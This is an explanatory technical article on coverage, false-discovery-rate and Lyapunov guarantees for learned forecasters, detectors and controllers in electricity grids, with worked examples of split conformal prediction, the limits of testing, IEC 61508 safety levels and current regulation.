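# Coverage, False-Discovery and Lyapunov Guarantees for Machine Learning in Critical Infrastructure

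## The three guarantees and the errors they bound

Machine learning fits a program's behaviour to data, whereas in older methods engineers wrote the rules by hand. Operators of power grids, water networks and road networks use it, or plan to, to forecast conditions, flag unusual measurements and choose control actions. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that electricity utilities already use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance work, but that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use.

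A learned component is a part of an infrastructure system that gets its behaviour from data. A guarantee is a proved statement that some error stays within a stated bound if stated assumptions hold. Forecasts, alarms and control actions go wrong in different ways, and each has its own guarantee: coverage for forecasts, control of the false discovery rate for alarms, and a Lyapunov certificate for controllers. Some researchers regard all three as essential, including Chandra, Navneet and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*.

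### A control room with three learned components

Engineers in the control room of a national electricity grid must keep supply and demand equal from second to second. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its nominal value, which is 50 hertz in Europe. If supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. In this case, the plant consists of the generators, transmission lines, batteries and customers' loads, but not the software that controls them.

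Suppose that this room has a learned forecaster, a learned detector and a learned controller.

The forecaster sizes reserves, the standby power that the operator buys in advance to cover errors in its forecasts of demand and wind. Evans, Kalair and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, built a prototype for Britain's grid operator. It has 24 models, one for each lead time from 1 to 24 hours, which use data such as wind-speed forecasts to predict the errors in the operator's other forecasts. By 11 a.m. the operator has a recommended reserve for each half-hour from 5 a.m. the next day to 5 a.m. the day after. The reserve has to cover the total shortfall when wind farms and cables to other countries deliver less power than forecast, other power stations have less spare capacity than forecast, and demand is higher than forecast. The project also produced a dashboard that shows control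 engineers the outputs when they decide about reserves, according to *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* by NESO, the present British operator. In the United States, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) has gone further and uses machine-learning forecasts in live operation to set some of its reserve requirements, as Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang (2026) describe in *Dynamic Reserve*.

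The harmful error here is an imbalance larger than the reserve. The operator then has no standby power left to close the gap and may have to cut customers off. Buying far too much reserve would avoid this, but it would cost more and increase emissions.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires grid operators in Europe to monitor power flows, voltages, frequency, reserves, generation and load in real time. The detector gives each sensor reading an anomaly score, which is higher the less the reading resembles normal operation, and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. The harmful error is producing many alarms that are mostly false, which can happen even when the detector is right about nearly every reading. Suppose 10,000 readings arrive in one scan and 10 of them come from faulty sensors. If the detector catches all 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the healthy readings,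 the engineers get about 110 alarms, of which about 100 are false. After a few shifts like this, they have good reason to ignore the alarms.

The controller adjusts generation to hold the frequency steady. Batteries and solar farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that can follow almost any rule relating power to frequency (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*). The learned controller is such a rule, converting the measured frequency deviation into a change in power. If it adds power while the frequency is already high, or corrects a dip so hard that the overshoot exceeds the dip, it makes the frequency swing further. Britain's Volta programme (Woodhouse, 2026) is a near counterpart in a real control room. It combines machine-learned forecasts with optimisers that look ahead and support the operators' dispatch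 decisions, a slower task than correcting frequency.

### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that the true value falls inside the predicted range. A coverage guarantee puts a floor under that probability:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

X is the information the forecaster has in advance, such as the wind forecast and the hour of the day. C(X) is the range the forecaster outputs, and Y is the imbalance that then occurs. α (alpha) is the error budget, the error rate that the operator decides in advance to tolerate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls this property marginal coverage. "Marginal" means that the probability is an average over all situations, calm nights and stormy evenings together.

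Evans and colleagues used a target of 1 in 365, so α is about 0.27 per cent. The target applies to half-hours rather than days. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so a reserve that only just meets the target falls short about 48 times a year, or roughly once every eight days.

European law sets a comparable number. Article 157 of the regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, requires operators to hold enough reserve to cover imbalances at least 99 per cent of the time in the historical record, separately for power shortages and surpluses. This corresponds to an α of 0.01 in each direction, and so up to 0.02 for a range with both an upper and a lower limit. However, the requirement applies to past records, whereas the coverage formula applies to a new half-hour whose outcome is still unknown.

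An infinitely wide range would satisfy the formula, so a supplier's coverage figure means little without the width that goes with it.

To apply the formula to real forecasts, engineers need a calibration set, which is labelled data that they keep out of training and use to set a threshold. For the forecaster, this could be last year's half-hours, each with the prediction the forecaster would have made and the imbalance that occurred.

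Last year's errors are informative about tomorrow's only under some assumption about how the two are related, usually exchangeability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines a list of random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint probability distribution. If the forecast errors for last year's half-hours and the error for noon tomorrow are exchangeable, tomorrow's error is no more likely to be the largest than any other. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable. Errors that a storm raises for ten half-hours in a row are not, because their order carries information.

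Distribution shift is a difference between the calibration data and the data the component receives in use. Ghesmati and colleagues list renewable generation, electrification, large AI loads and extreme weather as sources of growing variability on MISO's grid, and any of these can cause a shift. If the calibration set ends in December and a large data centre connects in March, the forecaster's errors from March on come from grid conditions that the calibration set does not contain.

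### The false discovery rate

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) defined the false discovery rate, or FDR, as the expected proportion of errors among the hypotheses that a statistician rejects. In the control room the hypothesis is that a given reading is normal. Rejecting it means raising an alarm, and an error is a false alarm. The guarantee is:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)] ≤ α

R is the number of alarms in a scan, V is the number of those alarms that are false, and E is the expected value, the average over many repetitions. Using max(R, 1) prevents division by zero, so a scan without alarms counts as zero. In the scan of 10,000 readings above, V/R was about 100/110, or 91 per cent. An operator who sets α at 0.1 asks for an average of 10 per cent or less.

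The false discovery rate (FDR) is an average, and single scans can be much worse. Course notes from the University of Helsinki distinguish the false discovery proportion, the share of discoveries that are false in one data set, from the FDR, the expected value of that share over many possible data sets. If nine scans have no false alarms and a tenth has only false alarms, the average is 10 per cent. The formula does not count missed faults, so a detector that never raises an alarm has an FDR of zero.

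Raw anomaly scores have no common scale. A score of 7.3 may be routine for one detector and alarming for another, and p-values solve this problem. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use them to test whether a new observation comes from the same distribution as a reference data set. A conformal p-value is the rank of the new score among scores from normal operation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

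p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (1 + number of calibration scores)

The detector's calibration set might hold 999 readings that engineers have confirmed as normal. If 4 of them score at least as high as a new voltage reading, the new reading's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. If the new reading is normal and exchangeable with the calibration readings, a p-value this low or lower occurs at most 1 time in 200. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) explains that smaller p-values are stronger evidence of an outlier.

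If no sensor were faulty, about 50 of every 10,000 readings would still have a p-value of 0.005 or less, and every alarm based on them would be false. A p-value of 0.005 therefore does not mean that the alarm has a 0.5 per cent chance of being false, although people often misread it that way. Bounding the FDR requires a further procedure that uses the p-values of all the readings together.

### The Lyapunov certificate

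The controller's guarantee comes from control theory. A state of the plant is a full list of the quantities that determine what happens next; for a grid, in the simplest useful model, these are the frequency and the phase angle of the voltage at every node. A trajectory is the path that the state follows over time from a given start. A Lyapunov function assigns to each state a number that behaves like energy in a system with friction. It is smallest at the desired state, x*, and it falls along every trajectory:

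V(x*) = 0, while V(x) > 0 and dV/dt < 0 for every other state x in the region that the proof covers

(This V is unrelated to the count of false alarms, which by convention is also written V.) Since V keeps decreasing and has its minimum only at x*, a trajectory that stays in the region must approach x*. Engineers then call the system stable, and V is the certificate of its stability.

Whether V falls depends on how the plant moves, so the proof needs equations for the plant. Cui and colleagues use the swing equation, a standard model of how frequency responds to an imbalance. At each node of the grid it reads:

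M · dω/dt = p − D · ω − u(ω) − power flowing out to neighbouring nodes

Here ω is the frequency's deviation from its nominal value, M is the inertia of the rotating machines, D is the grid's damping without the controller, and p is the net power entering at that node. The function u(ω) gives the power that the controller withdraws at a given deviation.

A single isolated node with p = 0 illustrates the certificate. The function V = ½Mω², which has the form of kinetic energy, changes at the rate −Dω² − ω · u(ω). A controller that withdraws power when the frequency is high and adds power when it is low makes ω · u(ω) positive, so V falls. If the controller pushes the wrong way hard enough to outweigh the damping, V rises and the frequency moves further from its target, so the harmful error appears here as a positive rate of change in V.

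On a real network, the proof seldom covers every starting state. The states from which it does establish a return to x* form the region of attraction. Cui and colleagues describe theirs as including all states in which the voltage angles at directly connected nodes differ by less than 90 degrees. If a disturbance pushes the grid outside this region, the certificate no longer applies, and the grid may or may not recover.

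### Statements about frequencies and statements about trajectories

Coverage and FDR guarantees both allow errors but limit how often they occur, with the limit set by α. A reserve shortfall tonight does not refute a 99 per cent coverage guarantee, which allows one miss in a hundred. Only a long record of misses could count against it. For the same reason, neither guarantee gives the engineer on duty any assurance about a particular half-hour or alarm.

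A Lyapunov certificate covers every trajectory that starts in the region of attraction, including those never tested, so it contains no α. A single trajectory of the model that failed to return to equilibrium would refute it. Lindemann and colleagues draw a similar distinction in verification, where engineers check a system against a formal specification. Classical methods check all possible behaviours, while statistical methods, which cope better with learned components, check all but a small fraction.

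However, "every trajectory" means only every trajectory of the model. Cui and colleagues use a form of the swing equation that assumes the lines lose no power and voltages stay at their nominal level. Their simulations use a more detailed generator model, but real generators are more complicated still. The proof does not cover grid behavior that the equations do not describe.

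## Why a good test record may not be enough, and what the rules require

Suppliers of learned forecasters, detectors and controllers usually offer a test record, perhaps a year of trial operation without a serious error. Such a record proves little about rare failures. This is the first reason to insist on a guarantee, even though guarantees take more work to obtain and operators accept test records for much of their other equipment.

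### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a component passes n independent trials without failing, and its true probability of failure in each trial is p. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set the 95 per cent upper bound at the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. To show that a component fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act), a tester needs 2,995 demands in a row without a failure. If there is one failure, the tester needs about 4,740 demands in total. Even a component that fails on only 1 in 10,000 demands, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 demands and so not passing the test.

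A reserve forecaster can collect 2,995 half-hourly trials in about nine weeks. The British reserve project's target of one shortfall in 365 half-hours requires only 1,092 half-hours without a shortfall, or 23 days. However, the formula assumes that trials are independent, and half-hours in the same storm are not. If errors come in runs of ten, nine weeks of data are equivalent to about 300 independent trials.

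For equipment that can cause a disaster, testing alone would take far too long to show that it is safe enough. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour in civil airliners. This limit is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to demonstrate that rate.

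Butler and Finelli of NASA did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

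Some testers try to save time by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement, a method called reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli applied it to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. The remaining faults are rarer, so each repair improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

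Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a tester should believe after a clean run. For someone with no prior opinion who has seen t₀ hours without a failure, they derive this probability of surviving a further t hours:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one year without failure, the chance of a second such year is only one half. A tester who can run a system for only 1,000 hours, and wants to conclude that it has even odds of surviving a million, must practically believe this before the test begins. That belief needs support from something other than the test, such as a proof.

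Simulation can make such long tests practical. Ten thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in about 12 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in their later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the results judges them correctly. If a learned controller runs for 3 billion simulated hours without failing, the test shows a low failure rate only for the simulated grid and the starting states sampled. A Lyapunov certificate also depends on a model of the grid, but it is not limited to sampled starting states.

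Redundancy does not make testing sufficient either. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written versions of a program that vote on each output, each wrong once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two will be wrong together about three times in 10¹² executions. But to check independence directly, a tester would have to observe these joint failures, which brings back the original problem. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and made far more coincident errors than they would have if they had failed independently. Three neural networks fitted to the same ten years of grid data have an obvious reason to fail together on a day unlike any in that data.

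Finally, a test record applies only to the version that the tester ran. Littlewood and Strigini point out that when programmers repair a fault, they may introduce a worse one, and only another long run can show that they did not. Retraining a neural network can change its response to every input. AMPYX CYBER's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) describes how a vendor's update can change an AI tool's behavior without changing the baseline configuration that North American utilities record under the security standard CIP-010, so the utility's change process may never register the update.

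### Inspection without a specification

Inspecting conventional software can show some of what tests cannot. A reviewer reads the requirement ("open the breaker if the current exceeds 2,000 amperes"), finds the instructions that implement it and checks that they match. This works poorly for learned components. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) say this is because data, rather than instructions, determine what a learned algorithm does. They list specifiability and verifiability among the main obstacles to certification.

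Engineers often use machine learning because they cannot write a full specification. If they could write down the correct imbalance forecast for every combination of wind, temperature and hour, they would program it. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) quotes the slogan that data is the new specification. Data make a poor specification, because a reviewer can check that the examples are correct and still not know what the network will do for inputs that fall between them.

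A standard measure of testing for ordinary code is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Testers have tried to adapt it to neural networks by measuring the share of neurons that the tests activate. But a neuron, unlike a statement, usually has no definite meaning, and Bensalem and colleagues report only a weak correlation between such measures and the defects that testers want to find.

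The three guarantees partly avoid this problem because each is a small specification. Engineers can require that the range contain the true imbalance 99 times in 100 without knowing the right forecast for every input. They can also require that the frequency return to 50 hertz without specifying how much power the controller should inject at each moment. In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error, they have to turn such a requirement into a numerical reward. Training then improves the reward, which may not be quite the same as meeting the requirement. A Lyapunov certificate tests the requirement directly.

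### Errors without a warning sign

Much mechanical equipment shows warning signs before it fails, such as a bearing running hot or a transformer humming. Littlewood and Strigini contrast this with software, where failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of a recognisable stress.

When conditions are unlike anything in its training data, a basic machine-learning forecaster still returns a number, with nothing to mark it as a guess. For example, its forecasts after a large data centre connects to the grid come with no warning that conditions have changed.

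The people around the component may not notice either. The United States' Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies warn that operators who depend on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skills they need to run the equipment by hand. Where AI acts directly on the plant, they add, a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

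A forecaster that outputs a range gives some indication of how uncertain the forecast is, and calibration bases the width of the range on past errors. But a miss within the allowed error rate still looks like any other forecast, and if conditions change, the guarantee stops holding, also without any visible sign. Silent errors are therefore at least as much a reason to monitor a component in service as to demand a proof beforehand.

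### Arguments against requiring guarantees

Some engineers doubt that anything can be proved about a real plant. Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a formal description, not to the real product. A theorem about the swing equation, for example, does not cover a protection relay that a technician has set wrongly. Civil and mechanical engineers deal with such gaps by adding a margin, such as by making a beam twice as strong as the calculation requires. Software usually has no comparable quantity that a designer could increase.

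Test records also apply only to conditions like those of the test, but a guarantee lists its conditions. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concludes that a useful claim of dependability must be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. An engineer can read that a stability proof holds while voltage angles differ by less than 90 degrees and check whether the grid stays within that limit. A year without failures also depended on that year's weather, load and network layout, but nobody has recorded which of them mattered. The advantage of listing conditions depends on how well they are then checked. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

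Another objection is that coverage and false-discovery-rate guarantees both rely on a finite calibration set, so for very rare disasters they have the same limits as tests. With 999 calibration readings, no conformal p-value can be lower than 1/1,000. A year of half-hourly errors gives a finite range only if α is at least 1 in 17,521, and an α of 10⁻⁹ would need 57,000 years of them.

But operators use these two guarantees for errors that they expect and can absorb, not for very rare disasters, and the data suffice for errors that common. For example, 364 calibration half-hours are enough for a target of 1 in 365. Calibration also moves the threshold until the error rate meets α, whereas a test only measures the rate. A Lyapunov certificate avoids the sample limit because its proof uses equations instead of a sample, but this makes it more vulnerable to the first objection. Every guarantee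 depends on data or on a model of the plant, and many depend on both.

Another argument is that safety depends on the whole system. A neighbouring country may send power in time to keep a reserve shortfall from doing harm, and even a forecast with perfect coverage is useless if the engineers ignore it. Bensalem and colleagues warn that analysing a learned component by itself can miss risks from its interaction with everything around it. According to CISA and its partners, adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the plant to fail, which must be added to the existing safety and incident procedures.

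The argument is correct, but it shows that component guarantees are insufficient, not that they are useless. Littlewood and Strigini would ideally judge a plant's safety using a model that takes the reliability of each computer as a parameter, and a proved bound is a better input than a guess. The same analysis can also show that a particular component needs no guarantee. If a separate, conventional device limits what a learned controller can do to the plant, most of the proof effort should go into that device.

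The last objection is that waiting for proof can prolong existing risks. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make errors fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the present risk long before anyone could prove it highly dependable. Grid operators see similar benefits. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, promotes machine learning for more accurate forecasts and for recommendations that help control-room staff decide faster in critical moments. If a regulator keeps such a tool out because it lacks a proof, customers bear the risk of the older method, whose error rate may never have had to meet any standard of proof.

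Supporters of guarantees can answer that "safer than present practice" is a claim about error rates and needs evidence. For forecasts and alarms this evidence is easy to get, because an operator can run the new tool beside the old one for some months and compare them. It is much harder to get for a controller, which has to act on the plant before anyone can see its effects. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that authorities could set less stringent requirements for some systems early in their working life. This would openly make the decision a political one about acceptable risk, and nobody would have to claim more than the technical evidence can prove. Ladkin (2005) is blunter, writing "Best simply to give them up" about claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

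These arguments for a guarantee are strongest when a component, such as the frequency controller, acts on the plant quickly with no person in between, and one failure could be very serious. For a forecaster whose output an engineer reviews the day before, a long record from varied conditions may serve almost as well as a guarantee, and calibration is worth having mainly because it takes little extra work.

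### A two-step statistical proposal

Bensalem and colleagues agree that guarantees are needed but argue that existing methods cannot provide them. They review work on verifying neural networks, most of which tries to prove that small disturbances to an input do not change the output. Solvers that give a definite yes or no work only on small networks. By 2023, methods that compute approximate bounds could handle about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in practical use had millions. Testing scales better but does not provide proof. They also consider an absolute guarantee of no failures infeasible because the environment is too uncertain.

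They propose to aim for a statistical guarantee instead:

P(err(φ) ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here φ is a requirement, such as "after the loss of any one power station, the frequency returns to within 0.2 hertz of its target in a minute". Under the formula, the error in judging whether the system satisfies φ should be at most ε, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. For a failure rate, the 3/n rule is the simplest statement of this kind. After 2,995 independent trials without a failure, a tester can set ε to 0.001 and δ to 0.05.

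In the first step, engineers analyse and test the whole system, largely in a simulation that combines models of the learned component, the conventional equipment and the surroundings. In the second, they analyse the learned component in detail. Because a neural network alone is unlikely to be free of serious errors, Bensalem and colleagues pair it with a monitor that checks each input while the system runs. The monitor groups similar past cases into boxes and records whether the network was right. The system accepts the network's output if the new input falls in a box where the network did well, and rejects it if the input falls in a box of bad cases.

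This leaves two probabilities to bound: the chance that the network errs on an input from a good box, and the chance that the monitor misjudges which inputs its boxes cover. For the first, the authors suggest standard tools such as Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed rate is likely to lie from the true one. If the network was right in all 1,000 independent cases in a box, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its error rate there at 3.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and the 3/n rule bounds it at 0.3 per cent. Dividing the data among many boxes leaves fewer cases in each and weakens both bounds.

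The authors leave combining the two probabilities into a single guarantee to future work, so an operator cannot yet use the proposal as a finished method. Their verdict on other work is also too broad. Conformal prediction, which they do not discuss, gives a provable bound on marginal coverage for a model of any size, as long as the data are exchangeable. A Lyapunov proof can also work for a large network if the network's structure forces its output to oppose the frequency deviation. The verdict does hold for the larger goal of proving a bound on the failure rate of a whole system that contains a large network and operates in an open environment.

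### Official guidance and European law

The guidance from CISA and its partners, which they issued on 3 December 2025, is the official document closest to the control room. It is voluntary. The agencies advise operators to:

- watch for drift, the loss of accuracy when new data differ from the training data;
- set thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control;
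- limit AI's active control of equipment where no person is in the loop.

They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because these models can make up plausible but false information.

The agencies come close to describing the false discovery rate when they discuss alarms. They warn that false alarms distract operators and cause further human error, and they tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. The same comparison revealed the problem with the detector that had 100 false alarms out of 110. But the guidance sets no limit. Its worked example, a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, has numerical targets for downtime (25 per cent less), maintenance costs (15 per cent less) and equipment effectiveness (10 per cent more), but requires only that false alarms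 be rare. An operator who wanted a number could set α to 0.1. The guidance does not mention coverage guarantees, control of the false discovery rate or Lyapunov certificates. The agencies do acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Annex III classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in running road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned frequency controller would probably qualify. Lawyers could argue either way about the reserve forecaster, because engineers and other equipment could stop a bad forecast from causing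 harm.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to maintain it throughout their life. Suppliers must declare the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. If a system continues to learn after sale, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. The Article does not define an appropriate level or mention any of the three guarantees. A supplier could meet the duty to declare accuracy with a coverage figure, but also with an average error, which gives no guarantee about the next forecast. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed these duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

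### Failure-rate bands in functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must work correctly to prevent injury or damage. Its basic international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates. One set of bands applies to equipment that is rarely called on to act, such as an emergency shutdown system, and the other to equipment that acts often or continuously, such as a controller. The table also gives the amount of failure-free testing needed, under the 3/n rule, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below the top of each band.

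| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

Testing is feasible for shutdown systems up to SIL 3 and perhaps SIL 4. For a controller, even SIL 1 needs 34 years of testing on one unit, or four months on a hundred identical units. Some authorities set stricter requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, which was 100 times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

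The bands also show how far a coverage guarantee is from a safety claim. A target of 1 miss in 365 half-hours allows about 0.0055 misses per hour. If every shortfall counted as a dangerous failure, that rate would be more than 500 times the highest that SIL 1 permits. The system is acceptable only because other layers of protection normally stop a shortfall from becoming dangerous, so the safety case has to rest on those layers.

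The standard does not rely on testing alone to establish the higher levels. It highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate by testing, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out. For software it relies mainly on good development practice, with stricter methods at higher levels. Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of the standard still could not agree on what following these practices shows about a system's reliability. In their view, good practice is evidence that software may be free of faults, not that its failure rate lies in a particular band.

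This reasoning does not apply well to learned components. Bensalem and colleagues observe that failures in neural networks are so easy to find that no one can assume a network has none. That leaves measuring or bounding the failure rate. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers should do this wherever they can, because those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He concedes that it will not always be practical.

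Standards bodies have begun to fill the gap. IEC 61508 itself dates from before modern machine learning, and its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. In 2024 the joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards;
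- technology that existing standards do not fully cover, but for which engineers can identify other suitable methods;
- technology for which no such methods are known.

The case for placing a neural network in the middle class is stronger if it has one of the three guarantees than if it has only a test record. However, TR 5469 is a technical report, which provides information but imposes no requirements. The committee then started work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set requirements.

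### Grid regulators in 2026

Reports of new "AI reliability standards" for the North American grid mostly concern computing sites whose electricity use can disturb the grid, not the use of machine learning to run it. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) describes standards that would apply to data centres and other computing sites that draw 50 megawatts or more at 100 kilovolts or above. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's reliability standards, sent its proposals to the federal energy regulator, FERC, in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

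Regulators have also started to look at utilities' use of AI, mainly as a security and oversight issue. In their 2026 audits, FERC staff raised AI tools as an issue of who can access protected systems, according to AMPYX CYBER's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that New York's regulators had audited how utilities use AI and warned of new risks to critical infrastructure from a "growing dependency" on it.

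An operator who wants one of the three guarantees will therefore generally have to write it into the purchase contract, along with the value of α, the assumptions and the conditions under which the guarantee ends. The closest rule to a coverage requirement now in force is the European requirement that reserves cover 99 per cent of past imbalances, which applies to the operator and not to the supplier of the forecasting model.

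## Establishing coverage for a forecast

The European rule concerns only past imbalances, but split conformal prediction uses the same kind of record to bound the chance that the next imbalance exceeds the reserve. The method works with any forecaster because it uses only the forecaster's errors.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

For a forecaster that sizes reserves, the engineers take four steps.

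1. **Split the data.** They divide past half-hours into a training set and a calibration set of n half-hours, fit the forecaster to the training set, and then leave it unchanged.
2. **Choose a score.** A score is a number that grows as the forecast gets worse. If f(X) is the forecast and Y the imbalance that occurred, a common score is the absolute error |Y − f(X)|. For upward reserves, where only shortages matter, the engineers can use Y − f(X), the amount by which the shortage exceeded its forecast.
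3. **Find the threshold.** They compute the score of every calibration half-hour, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, q is infinite.
4. **Form the range.** C(X) contains every value whose score would be at most q. With the absolute error this is f(X) − q to f(X) + q. With the shortage score it is everything up to f(X) + q, so the operator buys f(X) + q megawatts of reserve.

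The guarantee holds for any score, but the score affects how useful the range is. If the score is the absolute error, the range is as wide on a calm night as on a stormy evening. If a second model predicts the typical size σ(X) of the error, the engineers can instead use the absolute error divided by σ(X) as the score. The range is then f(X) ± q · σ(X), which is wider when the second model predicts larger errors.

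The split matters because a forecaster usually makes smaller errors on the data it was fitted to than on new data. A threshold set from training errors would be too low. The engineers must also choose the score before they look at the calibration set. If they try ten scores on it and keep the one with the narrowest ranges, the proof no longer applies.

### The rank argument

Angelopoulos and colleagues give the full proof in their textbook, but its core is short. We write S₁ to Sₙ for the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ for the score of the new half-hour. We assume that all n + 1 scores are exchangeable and, for simplicity, that no two are equal.

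By construction, Y falls inside C(X) exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, or in other words when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. Exchangeability makes every rank from 1 to n + 1 equally likely for the new score. The probability is therefore:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

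The inequality holds because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If no scores are equal, coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(n + 1). Equal scores can only raise coverage.

The "+ 1" counts the new score, which is ranked together with the calibration scores. With 100 calibration scores, the ordinary 99th percentile is the 99th smallest, which gives coverage of 99/101, or about 98 per cent. The conformal rule uses the largest score instead, which gives 100/101, or just over 99 per cent.

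The argument requires only exchangeability, and it holds for any error distribution, any n and a forecaster of any quality. Grid data recorded over time are only approximately exchangeable, and a change in conditions can make the assumption fail.

### A reserve with 99 per cent coverage

Let α be 0.01. With fewer than 99 calibration scores, k exceeds n and the rule gives an infinite reserve. With exactly 99, q is the largest of them. With 999, q is the 990th smallest, which leaves nine scores above it. Suppose the 990th score is 850 megawatts. If the forecaster predicts a shortage of 300 megawatts for 6 p.m. tomorrow, the operator buys 1,150 megawatts.

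The 99 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over half-hours. The operator has only one calibration set, and its scores may by chance be slightly low or high. If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the coverage a calibration set gives follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For 999 scores this is Beta(990, 10), with a mean of 99 per cent and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. About 46 per cent of such calibration sets give coverage below 99 per cent.

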